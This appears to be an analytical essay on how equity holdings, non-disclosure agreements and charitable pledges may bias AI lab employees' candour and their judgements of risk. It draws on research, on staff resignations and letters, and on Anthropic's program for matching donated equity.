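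In a 2022 draft, Sockin and colleagues found that the laws reduced firms' average ratings by about 5%. Reviews contained more negative material, and work-related complaints to federal agencies rose. Reviewers who posted something negative also became less likely to hide details about themselves, which suggests they had feared being identified.

The laws could hardly have changed what people had already seen at work, so the result reflects a change in candour. Early results from deHaan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Non-Disclosure Agreement and the Market for Talent*, suggest that workplace safety and other conditions improved after states passed such laws, so worsening conditions are unlikely to explain the result.

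A more serious problem is that the laws also strengthened workers' protection from retaliation, as Sockin and colleagues note in their working paper. Some reviewers may have spoken up because their employer could no longer easily punish them, and would have done so whatever their contracts said.

*Employee Non-Disclosure Agreements and Corporate News* (Holstead, Huang and Pinto, 2025) found a similar change in press coverage. After states weakened these agreements, the affected firms received more coverage than others, and it was more negative. The increase was mainly in non-financial news, such as articles about legal issues. This supports the Glassdoor result with different data, but both studies rely on the same kind of state law, so they don't settle whether the contracts or the fear of retaliation had kept people quiet.

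A 5% fall in ratings is also a poor guide to how much criticism the OpenAI exit agreements suppressed. The state laws freed people to discuss unlawful conduct, whereas OpenAI had prohibited criticism of any kind and threatened vested equity. The Glassdoor study does suggest that an employer can discourage criticism even when no equity is at stake.

### Surveys of AI lab staff

There is much less research on AI lab staff themselves. Perrigo (2024), in *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought*, described a government-commissioned report which found that workers at some leading labs had significant concerns about the safety of their work. Pay had therefore not removed everyone's doubts, but the finding doesn't show whether equity had kept anyone from voicing them publicly, or how common the doubts were, since worried people may be more willing to talk to investigators.

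More recent work has focused on company policy. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025) asked AI companies whether their policies protected people who reported concerns in good faith, even if they weren't certain a violation had occurred. At least four said yes. But these were the companies' own answers, and staff may be too worried about their jobs to use even a good policy.

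AIWI, an organisation that supports AI whistleblowers, has invited staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta to take an anonymous survey about how they experience risk and disclosure at work. It has promised a report. Staff who respond to a whistleblowing organisation may be unusually worried or unusually willing to raise concerns.

No published survey or study of lab staff appears to measure the effect of equity on either candour or belief. Jumps in the labs' valuations may offer a way to do so, because two similar engineers hired a few months apart, one just before a jump and one just after, can end up with very different fortunes. A researcher could compare their answers to an anonymous survey with what they say publicly. The study would need to compare people hired close to the jump, since those who joined years earlier may have thought differently about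 AI from the start.

### How far the results carry over to AI labs

A student in the experiments might gain a dollar or two by favouring her side, while a lab employee may own millions of dollars of equity. Larger sums probably give a stronger motive for bias, but they can also make people think harder if they are paid for being right. Lab staff have a financial reason to predict the company's revenue correctly, but much less reason to judge the chance of a catastrophe correctly, because nobody pays them for being right about that and the answer may come too late to matter.

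Bias is also harder to measure at a lab. Moore and colleagues could compare advisers with a panel of professors, and in the lawsuit the benchmark was a judge's award. Experts on AI risk disagree too widely to provide a similar benchmark, so a lab employee's low estimate of the risk may be biased or right.

Research on whistleblowers who report fraud is also an imperfect guide to AI labs. An accountant who finds false accounts can report a recognised wrong and show someone the documents. A researcher who believes that a model is too dangerous to release often has a forecast that reasonable colleagues dispute, so she can more easily justify staying silent, and others would find it harder to establish that she did. Rewards would also be harder to design, because a qui tam whistleblower receives part of the money that the government recovers, and a warning about a future accident recovers no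 money even if it is correct.

Random assignment made the experiments convincing, but lab staff choose their employer, partly because of what they already believe. Some joined because they thought AI was dangerous and wanted to make it safer. They had thought about the risks for years, while a student in the experiments had only a 27-page file. That might make them harder to sway, or give them better arguments for whatever their employer wants to do.

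## What lab staff did and said, and the equity pledged to charity

Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years as a researcher at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced on 8 September 2026 that he was leaving Anthropic. In posts that reached more than 100 million people overnight, he wrote that the two labs "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). He left without any Anthropic equity. He had been there four months, and he said staff must stay six before any of their stock vests (Mills, 2026, in *Scoop*). If his grant vested over the usual four years, staying two more months would have given him an eighth of it.

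Sceptics suspect that lab staff talk about extinction partly to make their products sound powerful. Coxon told Mills, "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation". Someone planning a publicity stunt would probably have waited two months for the shares, so forfeiting them is good evidence that he meant what he said. It also makes his favourable remark about Anthropic more credible. He said he had not seen the company compromise safety to outlast its competitors, though he feared it would later do so under pressure.

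On balance, his finances gave him a reason to keep quiet. He still holds OpenAI equity and depends on the company's tender offers to sell it. A scandal at Anthropic might help OpenAI, but he accused both companies, and the slower development he wants would presumably make OpenAI less valuable too.

We can infer little from Coxon's resignation about the colleagues who stayed. Some may share his fears but be waiting for their shares to vest, or think they can do more about the danger from inside. Others may disagree with him. Anyone who shared his fears but left quietly after a vesting date would have attracted no attention. Coxon also gave up only what anyone loses by resigning early, whereas Kokotajlo had risked equity he had already earned.

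### Zarkesh's letter

Shaya Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024, came to lead a research infrastructure team, and left around the end of August 2026. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, written a week after the listing, Zarkesh (2026) explained that he had left partly because he was no longer confident the world was better off for Anthropic's existence. After leaving, he had hundreds of conversations with staff at other labs, people in AI safety and journalists, and his doubts grew. He wrote that he had not fully appreciated the extent of his "own motivated reasoning" until he left.

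Zarkesh blames the belief that Anthropic must stay ahead. Someone who thinks Anthropic is more likely than its rivals to do good has an altruistic reason to keep it ahead, which makes compromising on safety easier to justify. Trusting the rivals more would weaken that justification, so this person has a reason to keep distrusting them. Zarkesh adds that people who see themselves as altruists find it very uncomfortable to consider that their work may do harm. He also says biases are hard to notice when clever, well-meaning colleagues share them.

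This reasoning doesn't depend on equity, since an engineer on a flat salary could follow every step of it. The flat-fee advisers in Moore and colleagues' experiment likewise favoured their clients. After almost two years, Zarkesh had probably vested nearly half of his first grant, and unless he has sold those shares, he still gains when Anthropic's share price rises. His beliefs changed along with his surroundings, while his financial interests changed much less.

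His account is open to doubt, because someone who has just resigned has a reason to believe that resigning was right, and his new acquaintances may have biases of their own. He had also begun to have doubts while he was still at the company. But Coxon, who had no Anthropic shares to protect, described something similar. He told Mills that there sometimes seemed to be "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which helped people justify pushing ahead.

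### Warnings from people who hold equity

Many people say alarming things about AI while they hold equity in a lab. Two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with Coxon's posts. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has called it risky to race towards AI that builds improved versions of itself. Fortune (2026) reported that he favours both voluntary steps to slow down and binding rules on every company. He presumably holds a lot of OpenAI equity, which such rules could make less valuable. Anthropic warned prospective investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026).

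Equity clearly hasn't stopped lab staff from talking about danger, but an Anthropic employee who is candid about extinction can still be biased about the company. A warning about AI in general carries little risk for her, and some investors may take it as a sign that the product is powerful. She would have more to lose by concluding that AI is dangerous and that Anthropic is making things worse. Zarkesh's letter explains how she can accept the danger without reaching that conclusion, because the more dangerous AI is, the more it seems to matter that the careful lab wins.

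The warnings in the prospectus are weaker evidence of candour. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, complained that the prospectus mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down both the danger and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. Lawyers shape such documents, though, so readers can infer little from the wording about what individual employees believe.

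### How Anthropic matches donated equity

Many of Anthropic's staff intend to give away much of their equity. Most of its early employees came from the AI safety community, and many also came from effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to decide how to do the most good, often through donations. Some effective altruists "earn to give", taking well-paid jobs to donate much of their income.

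Anthropic staff who joined by 2024 could pledge up to half of their equity to charity, and the company adds three shares for each one they give. Later hires can pledge up to a quarter, and the company adds one share for each. Canelakes reports that about half of the staff take part. He cites a TechCrunch estimate that they had pledged about $23 billion of stock, which would draw roughly $53 billion in matching shares at $95 each. If those figures are right, about two-thirds of the pledged stock qualifies for the three-to-one match. By comparison, Coefficient Giving, a large funder of effective altruist causes, has directed a little over $8 billion since 2014, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026).

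The matching shares carry almost no voting rights, so the charities gain wealth but little say in how Anthropic behaves. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, found that the filed contracts include irrevocable proxies signed by two charities that already hold Anthropic stock. The proxies let the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, cast the charities' votes.

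If an early employee with $8 million in vested shares pledged half, she would give $4 million and keep $4 million. Anthropic would add $12 million, so charities would get $16 million. The table compares her with an employee who pledges nothing and a later hire who pledges the maximum, each starting with $8 million. The figures don't include tax.

| | Employee keeps | Charities get | Employee's loss if the price falls 10% | Charities' loss |
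|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pledge | $8m | $0 | $0.8m | $0 |
| Joined by 2024, pledges half | $4m | $16m | $0.4m | $1.6m |
| Joined later, pledges a quarter | $6m | $4m | $0.6m | $0.4m |

The pledge halves the early employee's personal stake in the share price. Whether it makes her less biased depends on how much she cares about the charities. If she values a dollar given to them as highly as a dollar of her own, a 10% fall in the share price costs her the equivalent of $2 million, compared with $0.8 million if she had pledged nothing. If she values a dollar given to them at more than 25 cents of her own, the pledge has increased her overall stake in Anthropic's success. For the later hire, the threshold is 50 cents.

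The match can also make it harder to resign. Suppose half of the early employee's $8 million had not yet vested when she resigned. She would lose the $2 million she had meant to keep, and charities would lose $8 million, made up of the $2 million she had meant to give and the $6 million Anthropic would have added. An employee who is willing to give up her own money to leave may still hesitate if charities would lose money too.

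An employee who leaves can still donate her vested shares. Canelakes gives the plan's matching ratios but doesn't say whether Anthropic matches gifts from former staff. If it matched only gifts from current staff, an early employee would have a strong reason to stay until she could transfer her shares, which for most people means next spring. If former staff also get the match, it adds a reason to stay only for shares that haven't vested.

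Charities are exposed to the share price only until they sell their shares. Many employees will probably give through a donor-advised fund, which is a type of charitable account. Donors can't take the money back, but they advise on where and when to grant it. If the fund sells the shares at once and diversifies, the donor no longer has a charitable reason to care about Anthropic's share price, even if the money takes years to reach a working charity.

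### The founders' pledges

Anthropic's seven cofounders have separately pledged to give away 80% of their equity. Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, put their holdings at about $99 billion in October, based on the latest private price, which made the pledge worth nearly $80 billion. At the offer price a few weeks later, the pledge was worth $112 billion.

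The prospectus calls these pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and the founders have not settled the amounts, timing or recipients. The staff pledges are firmer, and one employee has described theirs as legally binding. A founder who keeps the promise will give away about $16 billion and have about $4 billion left. A 10% fall in the shares' value would cost the founder $0.4 billion and charities $1.6 billion, a thousand times the losses in the early employee's case. But until the founders transfer the shares, they can keep all of the money, so an outsider judging their conflicts of interest should count the whole stake as theirs.

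### Whether donors are less biased

That same employee, who has pledged half of their equity, argued in an online discussion before the listing that the equity barely affects their decisions. They said they don't notice the value of their shares influencing them when they push inside the company for something commercially costly, and that someone strongly driven by money would put more effort into reducing their taxes. They thought social and professional surroundings distorted judgement much more, and that even whether someone lives in Berkeley or San Francisco probably mattered ten times as much.

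Another participant objected that people aren't aware of everything that influences them. Moore and colleagues' results support this, because the advisers in their study underestimated their own bias. But the results also fit the employee's view that surroundings matter more than money. The point about taxes is weaker, because a person can neglect her tax return and still enjoy believing that her company is good for the world.

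The employee's best argument is that colleagues will give vastly more to the causes this employee favours than the employee ever could. Owning shares therefore hardly adds to the employee's existing altruistic reason for wanting Anthropic to succeed commercially. This is probably right, but it is not very reassuring, because it implies that a committed effective altruist at Anthropic would have a large stake in its success even if she owned no shares.

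Earning to give is harder to defend at an AI lab than in most well-paid jobs. It makes sense only if the job does less harm than the donations do good. A software engineer at an insurance company can probably settle that quickly, but people disagree about whether Anthropic's work makes the world safer or more dangerous. If an early employee decides that it is dangerous and resigns, her chosen charities may lose four dollars for every unvested dollar she had pledged. She may also be slower to suspect her motives for staying, because she isn't working there to get rich.

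Such donors may still have sound judgment. If Anthropic does reduce the danger, their work and their very large gifts both do good. But they can't easily tell whether they believe Anthropic reduces the danger because of the evidence or because so much good seems to depend on it.

### Charities that hope for lab money

The pledges may also affect people who have never worked at a lab. In February 2026, Anthropic recommended that leading AI companies commission independent bodies to review their safety claims, and required that its own reviewers have no financial interest in the company. Holden Karnofsky, who led that work at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, pointed out that Anthropic employees "could be a major source of donations" for the non-profits that might do the reviewing, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where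 will it go?*

Critics fear that the prospect of this money will make the charities less critical of Anthropic. Even if no donor threatens it, a charity that hopes for a large grant in 2027 has a reason to be polite about the company in 2026. As with OpenAI's unused threat to cancel equity, outsiders would see only an absence of criticism. Donors might also pass over Anthropic's opponents. One commenter on an effective altruist forum expected donors to be "hesitant to bite the hand that feeds them". Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient Giving of serving Anthropic's interests and refusing to fund her organisation for that reason.

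So far this is mostly a prediction. Transformer gives no example of a charity that dropped a criticism to please Anthropic's staff, and some prominent safety researchers openly broke with the company as the listing approached, when the expected donations were already huge. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher who co-founded an organisation that sets safety benchmarks, told Nolan that many researchers he knows think Anthropic "is the most likely company to get everyone killed". But the fear is about people who expect to receive some of the money, and these critics may never have expected any.

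A common reply is that the donors hold diverse views. So many employees take part in the match that it would be odd if none shared Coxon's opinions. By March 2026, staff had also given $401,250 to the campaigns of four politicians, including supporters of AI safety regulation. But Anthropic itself had given $20 million to a group backing some of the same candidates, so those gifts aren't evidence that staff will fund people their employer opposes.

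The reply has two other weaknesses. Donors with different opinions may still rely on the same few advisers, such as Coefficient Giving, which admits it holds "a concentrated share" of AI safety funding and has urged others to correct its blind spots. Donors also all benefit when Anthropic's shares rise, until they sell theirs. The reply would look much stronger if, after the lockup ends, a fair amount of staff money went to organisations that want to halt Anthropic's work.

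Earning to give is easier to defend when the money goes to global health, because a charity that distributes malaria nets doesn't evaluate AI models, so a donation can't soften its findings. The conflict arises for donors who fund AI safety, often the cause that drew them to a lab. They could leave the evaluators to other funders, and some evaluators already insist on this. METR takes no money from AI companies, their executives or people it works with directly on major risk decisions. Epoch AI, which tracks progress in AI, accepts money from large labs. As of March, the Center for AI Safety, FAR AI and MIRI, three other AI safety organisations, had no published policy on gifts from lab staff.

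### Divestment and disclosure

Some effective altruists want staff who assess risk to hold no equity in the lab. In the online discussion, one participant worried less about the employee than about a researcher who had moved to Anthropic from a major grant-maker and might one day need to be visibly free of conflicts of interest. The employee agreed that the researcher had a stronger reason to hold no equity. The employee had also considered irrevocably committing all of their own equity to charity, mainly so that Anthropic would have at least one employee who was plainly free of the bias that equity can create.

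Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the trust that can elect most of its board as "intended to operate as an independent body of financially disinterested trustees". If trustees judge better without a financial interest, the people who decide whether a model is safe to release presumably do too. But Mowshowitz reads the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust, and they have more to gain from a higher share price than almost anyone.

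Letting critics keep their shares may have a benefit. A participant in the online discussion thought that an employee arguing for caution might persuade colleagues better if she could point out that caution would hurt her equity as well as theirs. The participant thought this would fail with the public, because they can't easily tell what is in the company's interest and often assume that talk of extinction is good for business.

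Full divestment also requires selling the stake, not just moving it to a charity. Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, the couple behind Coefficient Giving and early investors in Anthropic, moved their stake into a non-profit to avoid profiting personally. They still have a charitable interest in Anthropic's success, because the non-profit will have more to give if the company does well. An early employee who turned down $8 million in equity would also remove her private interest, but charities would miss out on up to $16 million. Anthropic could avoid this by paying its risk assessors in cash and matching their donations in cash. They could then earn money to give away without depending on the share price, though they would still work for a company with an interest in their conclusions.

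Disclosure is easier. An employee who speaks publicly about her lab's safety could say roughly how much equity she holds, how much has vested and how much she has pledged. Charities could publish their gifts from lab staff, much as Transformer tells readers that Coefficient Giving is its main funder. But a reader who learns that a speaker owns $5 million of Anthropic stock still doesn't know how far to discount her opinion. And charities can't always name their donors, because many donor-advised funds let people give anonymously.
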